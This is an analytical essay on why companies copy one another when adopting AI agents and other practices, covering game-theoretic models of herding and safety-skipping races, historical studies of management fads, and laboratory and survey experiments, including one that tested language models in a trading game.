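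Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy each other even if their evidence is independent, so that being wrong together is no better for their reputations than being wrong alone. Wanting to look right is enough to make them copy. Suppose the agent has a 55% chance of working at the outset. If the first manager deploys it and the second has equally strong evidence against it, the evidence cancels out and the chance is 55% again. Deploying is more likely to prove right than not deploying, so it is better for the second manager's reputation. But if success earns the company $1 million and failure costs it $2 million, deploying loses the company $350,000 on average.

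Concern for reputation does not always make herding worse. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that it can lead managers to reveal evidence that they would ignore if they cared only about profits. A board could reduce managers' temptation to copy others by judging them on the evidence they had when they decided, as well as on the result.

### When skipping safety tests pays

Blame can also affect how much care a company takes. Suppose two firms are about to launch competing agents, and each can test its agent properly or skip the tests. Together they will earn 100, split equally if they make the same choice. If only one firm skips the tests, it launches sooner and earns 70, while the other earns 30. Skipping raises a firm's risk of a serious accident from 2% to 20%.

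Skipping earns a firm an extra 20 whatever its rival does, since it gets 70 instead of 50 or 50 instead of 30. It also adds 18 percentage points of risk. If an accident costs the firm *H*, the net gain from skipping is

20 − 0.18*H*.

The gain is zero when *H* is about 111. Below that skipping always pays, and above it testing always pays.

The firm's reputation may suffer less if its rival skipped the tests too. Suppose an accident costs 150 in general but only 75 if both firms skipped, because customers and courts blame a firm less for doing what everyone else did. The firm's expected earnings are then as shown in the last column, next to those for a fixed cost of 50:

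| | Accident costs 50 | Accident costs 150, or 75 if both skip |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 49 | 47 |
| Firm skips, rival tests | 60 | 40 |
| Firm tests, rival skips | 29 | 27 |
| Both skip | 40 | 35 |

With a fixed cost of 50, each firm does better by skipping tests whatever the other does, but both would do better if both tested. With shared blame, a firm does better by testing if its rival tests and skipping if its rival skips. Both testing and both skipping are then stable, and the firms can end up both skipping, the worse outcome, because each expects the other to skip. A firm does better by skipping when the chance that its rival will skip is above 47%.

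A herd and a dilemma look the same from outside if both firms are skipping their tests. If one firm started testing, the other would follow in a herd, but in a dilemma it would keep skipping its tests and take the larger share of the market.

The remedies differ for the same reason. In the dilemma, a promise from the rival to test does not help, because a firm that believes the promise still gains 11 by skipping. A regulator could fine firms more than 11 for skipping or raise their liability above 111, but it would have to keep the measure in place. In the herd, a fine of more than 8 would persuade both firms to test, and the regulator could then remove it. Credible assurance that the rival is testing would also be enough, and AI developers' published safety commitments might provide it. A more lasting remedy is to end the discount for shared blame, so that an accident costs a firm 150 whatever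 its rival did and testing is always the better choice.

The two automation models likewise call for different remedies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales its rivals lose when a firm automates that task. The tax is $50.40 per task in the ten-firm example. Firms would start automating again if the government abolished it. Banerjee and Wang propose payments from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams. The payments require no public money and end once all the teams are back, because firms then want to keep their teams.

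Better evidence about the agent can break a cascade, but it would change little in the safety example because both firms already know the risks. The calculations also leave out harm to customers, although the expected number of accidents rises from 0.04 to 0.4 if both firms skip their tests.

### Races to build powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied similar reasoning to a race to build the first transformative AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

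Suppose the teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, by *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*. But if the team was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*, it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams.

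Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk is zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leading team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. This information is about who is ahead, whereas the public reports that help companies in a cascade are about whether the technology works.

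The teams in this model choose their safety level only once. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race of many rounds, in which developers who take precautions pay more and progress more slowly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can race or slow down over time. They race if the hazard is low and slow down if it is high. At intermediate levels either outcome is stable, as in the example with shared blame. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a race of this kind, modelled by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. This is consistent with the 2013 result, because knowing that a rival is close can tempt a team to cut safety, but firms that have agreed to slow down also need to see whether their rival is doing so.

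Another important assumption in the 2013 model is that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this assumption to a pre-emption model, in which a firm compares going first with letting its rival go first. If the same catastrophe could follow either way, the harm doesn't affect the firm's choice, so firms deploy early however large the harm is. In the 2013 model, the shared disaster still restrains the teams, because each can make it less likely by choosing a higher safety level. The assumption also fits most company deployments poorly. If an insurer's claims agent fails, the insurer suffers far more than its rivals.

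*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that advocates of racing underestimate the risks and may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the safety example understates the harm from accidents, and restraint may be in each side's own interest.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's previous behaviour, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. In a pure dilemma, participants who cared only about their own payoffs would have had no reason to consider the opponent's last move unless they hoped to influence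 the opponent's next move.

### What insurance would change

Insurance reduces what an accident costs a company, so it could encourage both useful deployment and carelessness. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 companies over 300 days, with and without insurance against losses caused by AI. A language model, Qwen3-8B, made the companies' decisions based on their finances, their past losses and what other companies were doing.

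With insurance, 84.38% of companies were using AI at the end, compared with 74.97% without it. The average number of bankruptcies fell from 4.33 to 1.33. Insurance also made losses less contagious. The average correlation between levels of "panic" in different industries fell from 0.18 to close to zero. If actual companies behaved like this, insurance would lead more of them to deploy AI but make them less likely to abandon it together after a few bad accidents.

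The simulation is weak evidence about actual companies because it used one small language model and only three pairs of runs, in which the final gap in adoption ranged from 6 to 13 percentage points. Higher adoption is not necessarily better, since some companies that held back without insurance may have been right to.

Yuan and colleagues also held moral hazard constant, so the simulation cannot show whether insured companies become less careful. In the safety example, insurance could have that effect. If an accident always costs 150, an uninsured firm tests. If insurance pays 90 of this and the premium is the same for everyone, the firm bears only 60 and gains 9.2 by skipping the tests. If the insurer instead charges firms that skip for the extra claims it expects, their premium is 16.2 higher and testing is again more profitable. This works only if the insurer can find out whether a firm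 ran the tests.

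## Historical studies of how companies copy and drop management practices

The models above explain how sensible managers could make a mistake by copying one another. Testing whether they do requires records of who adopted a practice, when, and how long they kept it. AI agents are too new to have a long record, so the best evidence comes from older practices. Sociologists and management scholars have tracked hiring exams, quality programmes, layoffs and online shops, in one case for more than fifty years.

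### Three pressures towards sameness

Many of these studies test ideas from DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), an essay on why organisations in the same field grow alike. Its central paradox is that "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them". DiMaggio and Powell called this process isomorphism and described three kinds:

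- Coercive isomorphism comes from outside pressure, such as a law, or a demand from a customer or funder the organisation cannot afford to lose.
- Mimetic isomorphism is imitation under uncertainty. An organisation that does not know what works copies one that seems to be doing well.
- Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. Managers who took the same degrees and belong to the same associations tend to favour the same solutions.

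Only mimetic isomorphism is clearly herding. If a parent company orders its insurers to use AI agents, they will do so even if no other insurer uses them. Shared training is harder to classify. Two managers who learned the same doctrine at business school may both deploy agents without looking at each other, but their teachers may have learned the doctrine by watching other companies.

DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to become similar faster when they depend on the same source of money, have vague goals, use technology that nobody understands well, and are run by professionals. The condition about technology applies to AI agents. But organisations can converge on useful practices as well as useless ones, so growing similarity alone doesn't show that they chose badly.

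### Consultants, gurus and the business press

For a long time, research on how innovations spread mostly assumed that they benefit their adopters. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, argued that this assumption made it hard to ask why inefficient practices spread, or why companies reject efficient ones. Companies might adopt a practice because a powerful outsider forces them to, because they copy one another, or because they follow promoters such as consultants. Abrahamson called the second case a "fad" and the third a "fashion", but most writers use the terms interchangeably.

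*Management Fashion*, a later paper by Abrahamson (1996), focuses on the promoters of management techniques. It describes a fashion as a short-lived shared belief that a technique is at the forefront of management progress. Shareholders and employees expect managers to use methods that are both efficient and up to date. Since it is often hard to tell which methods are efficient, managers can reassure people by using the ones everyone currently believes in. No method stays new for long, so there is always demand for another.

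Consulting firms, management gurus, the business press and business schools compete to meet this demand. Abrahamson compared them to publishers and record companies, which choose a few works from many, polish them and promote them. A consulting firm similarly picks a technique that managers seem ready for, writes the case for it and sells it.

Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a group of workers who meet to discuss how to improve their product. Nearly a third of US organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting circles between 1980 and 1982, and one estimate put the share among the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, at 90%. The number of articles about circles rose quickly, began to fall after 1983, and by 1986 had returned to its level before the boom. More than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted circles in the 1980s had abandoned them by 1987.

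Abrahamson thought managers also adopt fashionable techniques to deal with real problems created by technical and economic change. In a reply to critics, *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* (1996), Abrahamson complained that both hostile and friendly readers had missed this point. A consultant's sales campaign for AI agents could therefore coincide with a real improvement in the agents, and a company might respond to both.

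It is also unclear how much power the promoters have. Articles about a technique may persuade companies to adopt it, or journalists may write about it because companies have already adopted it. Abrahamson and Michigan write in *The interrelation between supply and demand in the market for management fashions* that most researchers have studied either the promoters or the users. The few who studied both disagree about whether each side influences the other.

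### Early adopters and late adopters

Companies' circumstances should predict which of them adopt a practice better when they choose it because it suits them than when they copy others. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker used this idea in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983) to study civil-service rules, under which US cities hired staff by examination instead of political loyalty. The paper covered 167 cities from 1880 to 1935.

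In states that required civil service rules, cities adopted them quickly. Elsewhere the rules spread gradually, and a city's size and the makeup of its population helped predict whether it would adopt them only until about 1915. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters were solving their own problems, while later ones were following what had become the accepted way to run a city.

Late adopters may have had reasons that Tolbert and Zucker did not measure, which weakens this argument. In *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, Ruhil (2003) studied a sample of 252 cities between 1900 and 1940 and found that when and where reform came depended largely on city and state circumstances, including the length of politicians' terms, the share of residents born abroad and whether the state had its own merit system. Cities whose firefighters had organised early were also more likely to adopt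 the rules, which protected employees from dismissal for political reasons. Cities rarely dropped the rules later, so the reform was not a fad, even if many cities were copying others.

Late adopters may also use a practice differently from early ones. Total quality management is a set of methods for reducing errors and improving performance throughout an organisation. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, studied its spread through more than 2,700 US hospitals. Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs to become more efficient, while later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy from it.

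Westphal and colleagues predicted that hospitals with more standard programmes would have more legitimacy but be less efficient. They also predicted that having more partners with quality programmes would make an early adopter's own programme less standard and a late adopter's more standard. The evidence strongly supported their overall account, according to *Customization or conformity?*, AcaWiki's online summary of the paper. Hospitals may have first exchanged lessons about what worked and later passed on a template.

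Two insurers could thus buy the same agent two years apart for different reasons and with different results. The first may have worked out which claims the agent can handle, while the second just installs the usual version. But imitation may not explain all of the difference between early and late adopters in the hospital study. The hospitals with the most to gain from quality management probably adopted it first, and the late ones might have gained little even from a programme they designed themselves.

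### What companies choose to copy

In a 1997 article, Pamela Haunschild and Anne Miner examined how companies chose investment banks to advise them on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. The article, which followed Haunschild's 1996 working paper *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, distinguishes three ways of copying. Companies may choose the bank that most others use, the bank used by companies of a certain kind, such as large ones, or the bank whose clients seem to have had good results.

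Each of the three affected the choice independently, but companies considered other clients' results only when those results were very conspicuous. Uncertainty made companies more likely to choose the most commonly used bank. The sources disagree about whether it also increased copying based on results. The working paper reports that it did not, while Haunschild and Miner's published abstract says that it did in some cases. According to a Stanford University press release, uncertainty weakened companies' ability to learn from others' outcomes.

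If companies choose AI agents in the same way, the number of users will influence them most when they find the technology hardest to judge. In a cascade, that number is a poor guide. A bad choice of investment bank is easier to correct than a bad choice of AI agent, because companies can hire a different bank for the next deal.

Learning from peers' results may be more useful than copying their decisions, as the history of online selling suggests. A study of 387 listed retail chains tracked their decisions to open online shops from 1995 to 2018. Through 2001, the chains responded both to whether their peers had gone online and to how those peers had fared. From 2002, they responded only to how their peers had fared. They responded to the decisions of both similar chains and top performers, but only to the results of top performers.

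This study also deals with the problem Manski described, that companies may act alike because they face the same conditions. It uses peer groups that only partly overlap. Suppose a bookseller watches a toy chain, and the toy chain watches a clothing chain that the bookseller ignores. If the clothing chain goes online, the toy chain may follow, for a reason unrelated to the bookseller's circumstances. If the bookseller then goes online too, imitation is a more likely explanation. The method fails if the clothing chain affects the bookseller in some other way, for instance by taking its customers.

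The retailers were herding, but they were responding to a real change. Online sales rose from about 1% of US retail sales in 2001 to about 10% in 2018, according to the US Census Bureau. A chain that followed its peers was right about where the industry was heading. It could still have moved too early, because an online shop that loses money for ten years may leave a chain worse off than one opened eight years later. AI agents could likewise become standard in insurance even if many insurers deployed them prematurely.

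### Rewards for looking modern

Managers may gain from a popular practice even when their companies do not. Barry Staw and Lisa Epstein tested this on large US industrial companies in *What Bandwagons Bring* (2000). They counted news reports that linked each company with quality, teams or employee empowerment, and measured how far it had implemented total quality management.

Companies associated with these techniques did not perform better financially, but they were more admired, and people rated them as more innovative and better managed. Their chief executives also earned more. Reputation may partly explain which companies were associated with the techniques, since reporters may look for examples at companies they already admire. The higher pay would still give a chief executive a reason to adopt a popular technique that does not increase profits.

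These are rewards for adopting a practice, but a study of layoffs in Japan gives better evidence of protection from blame. Large Japanese companies traditionally kept their permanent employees until retirement, and the public criticised those that broke the custom. In *Safety in Numbers* (2001), Christina Ahmadjian and Patricia Robinson studied how job cuts spread among listed companies between 1990 and 1997, after Japan's boom ended.

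Economic trouble started the job cuts. Old, large and highly reputed companies were slower than others to make them at first, but these differences shrank as cuts became common. Ahmadjian and Robinson concluded that companies had found safety in numbers, because each new round of layoffs attracted less notice and criticism. But the slump lasted for years, so some reputable companies may simply have run out of other ways to save money. The case shows that layoffs can spread from company to company without any new technology. A wave of job cuts that executives attribute to AI could include some of the same behaviour.

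The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt a formal structure to satisfy outsiders while keeping it apart from their daily work. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that share prices rose when large US companies announced long-term incentive plans for executives, even at companies that went on to make little or no use of the plans.

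Companies can adopt a practice symbolically without intending to deceive anyone. For *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management* (1998), Mark Zbaracki interviewed people in several organisations that were using total quality management. Managers began with optimistic accounts they had heard elsewhere and struggled with the statistical methods. They then told others about their successes but left out the failures, so the next organisation heard an overly favourable account.

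Symbolic adoption could make copying more harmful. An insurer that announces an agent but uses it on only 2% of calls will have few failures to report, and its rivals may take this as a sign that the agent works well. But symbolic adoption also does less direct damage than real deployment, since an insurer that copies only the announcement has not put its customers at risk.

### Why companies give a practice up

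*In Search of Excellence* (2001), by David Strang and Michael Macy, simulates the spread of practices with little or no value, whereas Almirall and colleagues simulated the spread of a superior technology. Strang and Macy's simulated companies copied the practices of the most successful companies and dropped them when their own results were disappointing. Even worthless practices could spread in waves and then collapse.

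In a simplified example, 1,000 companies can adopt a practice that has no effect. Each year, half the companies do badly by chance, and any of these using the practice drop it for good. One company in ten has an outstanding year, also by chance. If it uses the practice, ten other companies hear its story, and those that have never tried the practice adopt it.

If 20 companies start, 185 are using the practice after eight years, but fewer than 40 after fifteen. By then about 800 have tried it. The number of users begins to fall once half of the companies have tried the practice, because there are too few newcomers to replace those that leave. This happens even if nobody discovers that the practice is useless. The success stories are true, but they mislead because nobody writes about the users that had an ordinary year or the companies that did just as well without the practice.

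Real decision-makers can suffer the same disappointment. In *Fool's Gold* (2001), Hayagreeva Rao, Henrich Greve and Gerald Davis studied Wall Street analysts, who forecast companies' profits and choose which companies to cover. They found that analysts were more likely to begin covering a company if other analysts had recently done so. Those who followed their peers tended to overestimate the company's profits and were more likely to stop covering it later.

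One objection is that exciting news about a company could both attract many analysts at once and make all of them too optimistic. But if copying was the cause, researchers could test for the same effect in AI deployment. Companies that deployed agents because others had should be more likely to withdraw them than companies that relied on their own trials, even if both groups bought the same product.

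Companies also copy one another when they drop practices. In *Jumping Ship* (1995), Greve examined US radio stations that played "easy listening" music, a format that was losing its appeal to advertisers. Stations were more likely to drop the format when others they could observe had dropped it. The models of sudden exit predict this pattern, but advertisers' loss of interest affected all of the stations and would have caused some of them to drop the format around the same time anyway.

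The people who promote a practice can also abandon it. In *Management Fashion*, a 1999 article on the life cycle of fashions, Abrahamson and Gregory Fairchild returned to quality circles. They found that different kinds of promoters started and stopped writing about circles at different times, which helped to explain the shape of the boom. Events outside the market for management ideas also mattered. The boom came when US manufacturers were losing sales to Japanese rivals, and circles were a well-known Japanese method.

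Articles about quality circles were emotional and enthusiastic while the circles were becoming popular, and became more careful and qualified as interest faded. Abrahamson and Fairchild saw this as a form of superstitious learning. If managers see careful analysis only when a technique is losing popularity, it comes too late to help most of those who adopted it. Enthusiastic coverage is still a poor predictor of failure, because techniques that last can attract it too.

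These studies suggest that companies can drop a practice because their own results are poor, other companies have dropped it, or its promoters have moved on to something newer. There is less evidence in them about timing. Quality circles went from boom to widespread abandonment in about seven years. In *Knowledge Management: Another Management Fad?* (2002), Leonard Ponzi and Michael Koenig counted articles on three earlier fads and concluded that a management movement can usually be recognized as a fad in about five years. A practice can also become popular again. Abrahamson found three separate swings in the number of articles on employee share ownership between 1914 and 1986.

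Applying the five-year figure to AI agents would be unwise. Article counts measure how much people talk about a practice, and companies may keep using it after the talk has stopped. A quality circle is also easy to end, since the company only has to cancel a meeting. An insurer that has dismissed its claims staff must hire and train new people before it can stop using an AI agent, so it may keep a poor one for longer. Unlike quality circles, AI agents may also improve on their own while companies wait, so a disappointed insurer may expect the next model to be better and could reasonably replace its agent instead of giving up on AI.

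### Is "fad" just a name for what failed?

People often decide that a practice was a fad only after it has disappeared. If online sales had stalled after the dot-com crash, business historians would probably call the rush to open online shops a fad and cite the herding as proof. A researcher who picks famous failures and finds that companies copied one another has learned little, because companies may have copied one another just as much when they adopted practices that succeeded.

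Abrahamson defines a management fashion by how it spreads. A practice counts as a fashion only if promoters created the belief in it. A rise and fall in popularity is not enough, because a regulator may require a practice and later withdraw the rule, or the problem it solved may go away. This definition avoids judging a practice by its outcome, but successful technologies have promoters too, and promoters' influence is hard to measure.

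A prediction made in advance is more convincing. The researchers who estimated that 90% of the Fortune 500 had quality circles also predicted, in 1985, that their use would decline. The number of articles was already falling, which gave the researchers some warning, but most of the companies did drop their circles within a few years. Ponzi and Koenig's five-year rule can also suggest that a practice is not a fad. When they applied it to knowledge management, an approach to sharing expertise within a company, they found that it had already lasted longer than the typical fad.

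Researchers could follow hundreds of techniques from the start, including those that lasted, and measure how a technique's risk of disappearing changes with age. The risk should fall if techniques tend to become established and rise if managers tire of them.

Another part of the objection is harder to answer, because dropping a practice does not show that it was useless, and a company may keep the methods under another name. Many authors list total quality management among the fads, yet Alexander, Weiner and Griffith found that quality improvement had a measurable effect on performance, as judged by cash flow and cost per case, in a sample of 1,784 US community hospitals. They used a statistical method intended to reduce the chance that the result only reflected better-run hospitals adopting more of it. Among other studies of total quality management, some found gains, some found no effect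 and at least one found a loss.

The results may differ because the programmes differed. Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal found in 1997 that companies that had won quality awards increased their operating income more than similar companies did. Award judges choose companies that carried out their programmes well, so this finding is weak evidence about the average adopter. It is consistent with the hospital evidence that a practice can help organisations that adapt it and do much less for those that introduce it to look modern.

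Researchers can already check whether companies are adopting AI agents quickly and how much evidence they had when they deployed them, but it is too early to tell whether most companies will eventually drop the agents. Calling the whole wave of adoption a management fad is therefore a forecast, even if some deployments were premature.

### Isomorphism and AI

Scholars have mostly applied these ideas to AI by treating it like any other technology that organisations adopt under outside pressure. Endacott and Leonardi, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, mention research that found organisations were more likely to invest in AI when they felt pressure to satisfy customers and become more competitive. That pressure could come from rivals' example or directly from customers, so the finding is consistent with both herding and ordinary competition.

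Endacott and Leonardi argue that AI can make organisations alike after they have adopted it. A vendor's system learns from the combined data of many customers and picks whatever is likely to work for the average one. If a person types "I hope" in an email, the software may suggest "this finds you well", and as more people accept the suggestion, their emails become more alike. A company that hands over hiring, scheduling or customer service to such a system may drift towards average practice in the same way, even without watching other companies or knowing that it is changing.

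Galang, Nylund and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Algorithmic Isomorphism* that deep learning algorithms, rather than human choices, will come to determine the form of organisations. Both works are theoretical, although Endacott and Leonardi draw an example from their research on AI scheduling tools. The pull towards the average may be weaker with agents that follow written instructions, because a company can give them its own rules, but many companies will probably keep the default settings.

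If Endacott and Leonardi are right, two insurers might start settling claims the same way without copying each other, because the same vendor's agent could be making the decisions for both. To detect herding, a researcher would have to study how each insurer decided to buy the agent.

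## Experiments on following others, in laboratories and in companies

It is seldom clear from historical records whether companies were copying one another or reacting to the same events. Experiments can help separate the two because researchers control what each participant sees. In laboratory experiments, volunteers hold private clues and watch one another choose. In experiments within business surveys, researchers tell a random half of the companies the true number of adopters, then compare their plans with those of the other half.

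### Guessing games with private clues

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the cascade model into a guessing game. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*. The experimenters picked an urn at random. The players then took turns to draw a ball from it in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought had been picked. A right answer earned $2.

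If the first two players both name the urn with more *a* balls, the third should agree with them even after drawing a *b*. Such cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made them possible.

People do sometimes set aside their own evidence. Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 such experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* to find out whether they do it often enough. The pooled data included enough decisions to estimate which choice would have paid best in each situation, given the mistakes that earlier players actually made. When it paid to follow the others against their own clue, players earned only 53% of the possible payoff, barely more than they would have earned by guessing. On average, they went against their own clue only if the odds that it was wrong were better than two to one, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

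In the earlier example, the odds are 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1, that the third insurer's bad trial is misleading. A typical player in its place would follow the first two insurers, but only just. If the insurer suspected that one of them had deployed carelessly, the odds would drop and such a player would rely on the trial instead. This stubbornness hurts the player but helps those who choose later.

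The results are evidence against the idea that people are generally prone to copying. But the games leave out most of what might make executives copy, such as losing customers to a faster competitor or having to explain a mistake to a board. Players also know exactly how accurate the clues are, whereas a chief executive who doubts the company's own trial may be more willing to trust other people's decisions.

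### Language models that ignore the crowd

Companies can also take advice from AI systems, which might copy others more or less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested four language models in an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro, which have since been replaced by far stronger ones.

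The players trade an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and everyone can see the earlier trades. In the first version of the game, the price fully reflects those trades, so after two purchases it is 84.5. A trader with a good signal then values the asset at 92.7 and should buy, while a trader with a bad signal values it at 70 and should sell. Because the price already reflects what the others know, everyone should act on their own signal.

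In the second version the price moves much more slowly than the evidence, and in the third it stays at 50. With a fixed price the game is equivalent to the cascade model, so even a trader with a bad signal should buy after two others have bought. The fixed-price version is the closest to AI deployment, since a vendor does not usually raise the price of an agent whenever another company's choice suggests that it works.

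The models herded less than the professionals. In the first version, the models acted on their own signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the second, the figures were 97% and 51%. When the price was fixed, the models acted on their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, although herding would have been the better choice in about a third of decisions.

This independence came partly from overlooking useful evidence. Hansen and Lee asked the models to explain each decision, and in nearly two thirds of the explanations the model worked out the asset's value from its private signal alone. In one game the price had fallen to 15.52 after a run of sales. An agent deciding what to do with a bad signal chose to buy, reasoning that the asset still had a 30% chance of being worth 100 and was therefore worth 30. It ignored what the other traders' sales implied about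 the asset's value.

The models could also misread their own signals. None of them made an outright error when the signals were white and blue. When red stood for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

In a further test, the prompt included an explanation of when herding was most profitable. Herding in the slow-price version then rose from zero to 47% of decisions, though it would have been the most profitable choice in 82%, and the average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A general instruction to make money had much less effect. Models told to act as profit-maximising professional traders behaved much like models given no role, and raising the currency's value to a million pounds per unit also made little difference.

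Tuning an AI adviser for profit might therefore make it more likely to follow the crowd, if it learns from the tuning when following is profitable. Even if an adviser never copies others, thousands of companies that consult it could act alike, as in Wang's model of a shared forecast. Hansen and Lee left that possibility to other researchers.

### How a random figure isolates imitation

In the formula given earlier, *m* = *bm* + *a*, an adoption rate *m* could come from imitation (*b*) or from companies' own reasons (*a*). An information-provision experiment changes what some companies believe about *m* without changing *a*. Suppose a much better claims agent comes out in the week of the survey. It is equally good news for insurers that are told the true adoption figure and those that are not, so it cannot explain why the first group plans to spend more. With enough companies, random assignment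 also evens out differences between the groups in size, wealth and enthusiasm for technology.

In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment within the Bank of Italy's annual business survey. About 3,080 firms answered the relevant questions in 2025. Each firm first guessed what share of companies of similar size in its sector were using robots or AI. A random half then received the actual share, calculated from the previous year's survey. Finally, every firm forecast the share for 2027 and gave its own plans for that year.

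The information raised the average forecast of rivals' adoption from 19.3% to 27.4% and the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. Plans to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 percentage points and plans to use generative AI fell by 0.2, but chance could easily account for both changes. Before the survey revealed the figure, the two halves had reported almost exactly the same use of robots, as expected from a fair draw.

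Some respondents may have said what they thought the Bank of Italy wanted to hear. But Cullen and colleagues point out that there is no obvious reason why this would affect answers about robots but not those about AI.

### The two-stage estimate

A comparison of averages does not measure how strongly firms react to their rivals, because some firms already had a fairly accurate idea of rivals' adoption and others gave the new figure little weight. A two-stage estimate accounts for this by measuring how much firms' plans changed for each point that the information moved their forecasts.

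The first stage measures the change in forecasts. For every point by which a firm had underestimated its rivals, the information raised its forecast by about 0.339 points. The chance that the firm planned to use robots rose by about 0.242 points. Dividing one by the other gives the reaction to a one-point change in the forecast:

0.242 / 0.339 ≈ 0.71.

A firm that had guessed 30 points too low would raise its forecast by about 10 points and its chance of planning to use robots by about 7. In the full calculation by Cullen and colleagues, each one-point rise in the forecast raises that chance by 0.704 points. The calculation compares firms that started with similar errors, so it separates the effect of the information from other differences between well-informed and badly informed firms.

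The estimate of 0.704 assumes that the information changed firms' plans only by changing their forecasts of what rivals would do. If it also convinced some firms that robots were useful without changing those forecasts, the estimate is too high. The estimate describes firms that changed their forecasts and may not apply to those that ignored the information.

The formula needs the same kind of adoption on both sides, so 0.704 is not a direct measure of the strength of imitation, *b*. The forecast covered the use of robots or AI, while the estimate covers plans for robots alone. If *b* were 0.704, each point of adoption that firms chose for their own reasons would grow to about 3.4 points once they had all reacted to one another, but the true multiplier could be quite different.

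A flaw in the survey also complicated the calculation. About 95% of firms could change their guess after seeing the true figure. Guesses were more accurate in the informed half, which suggests that some did. Cullen and colleagues therefore replaced all the guesses with predictions based on firms' characteristics, using the uninformed half to estimate how characteristics relate to guesses. This makes the estimate noisier but does not affect the simple comparison of plans between the two halves.

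### Why Italian firms did not respond on AI

The survey gave firms one figure for both technologies, so a manufacturer may have thought mainly of its rivals' robots. Cullen and colleagues offer two other explanations. About half of the uninformed firms already planned to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. Most AI use was also still experimental, while firms tended to use robots extensively, so news about AI may have seemed less urgent.

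The experiment could also have missed a real effect on plans for AI. The 90% confidence interval for predictive AI extends to an increase of 7.4 points, which is larger than the measured effect on robots. The evidence for a difference between robots and AI is slightly stronger among the firms that had underestimated rivals the most. Their plans for robots rose by 11.2 points, while their plans for the two kinds of AI rose by only 0.2 and 1.8 points.

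### Domestic and foreign rivals

A later experiment, which covered only AI, did find that firms respond to information about similar companies. In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) studied 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries, using a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission in the last quarter of 2025. Firms guessed what share of similar companies had invested in AI by June 2025, first in their own country and then in Germany, France and Italy. A random half received both true figures.

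Informed firms expected to put 10.13% of their investment over the next twelve months into AI, over a fifth more than the 8.33% uninformed firms expected. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Baumann and colleagues estimate that firms gave the new domestic figure a weight of 0.35 and their original guess a weight of 0.65. A firm that guessed 15% and then read 35% would move to 22%. The Italian firms gave the new figure even less weight, about 0.26. Like the players in the urn games, companies held on to their own view, although some caution was reasonable because the figures came from small groups of respondents, 56 on average and in one case only three.

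Firms received both figures together, so Baumann and colleagues separated their effects by comparing firms whose guesses had been wrong in different ways. For example, a Portuguese firm that was right about Germany, France and Italy but guessed 20 points too low for Portugal would learn mainly about domestic rivals, while one that was right about Portugal but wrong about the other three countries would learn mainly about foreign rivals. Each extra point of expected investment among domestic peers raised a firm's planned AI share by 0.57 points. The estimate for foreign peers was −0.22 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

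These estimates fit the overall result. The information raised the expected share of investors by 4.3 points at home and 3.3 points abroad, and

0.57 × 4.3 − 0.22 × 3.3 ≈ 1.7,

which is close to the 1.8-point difference between informed and uninformed firms.

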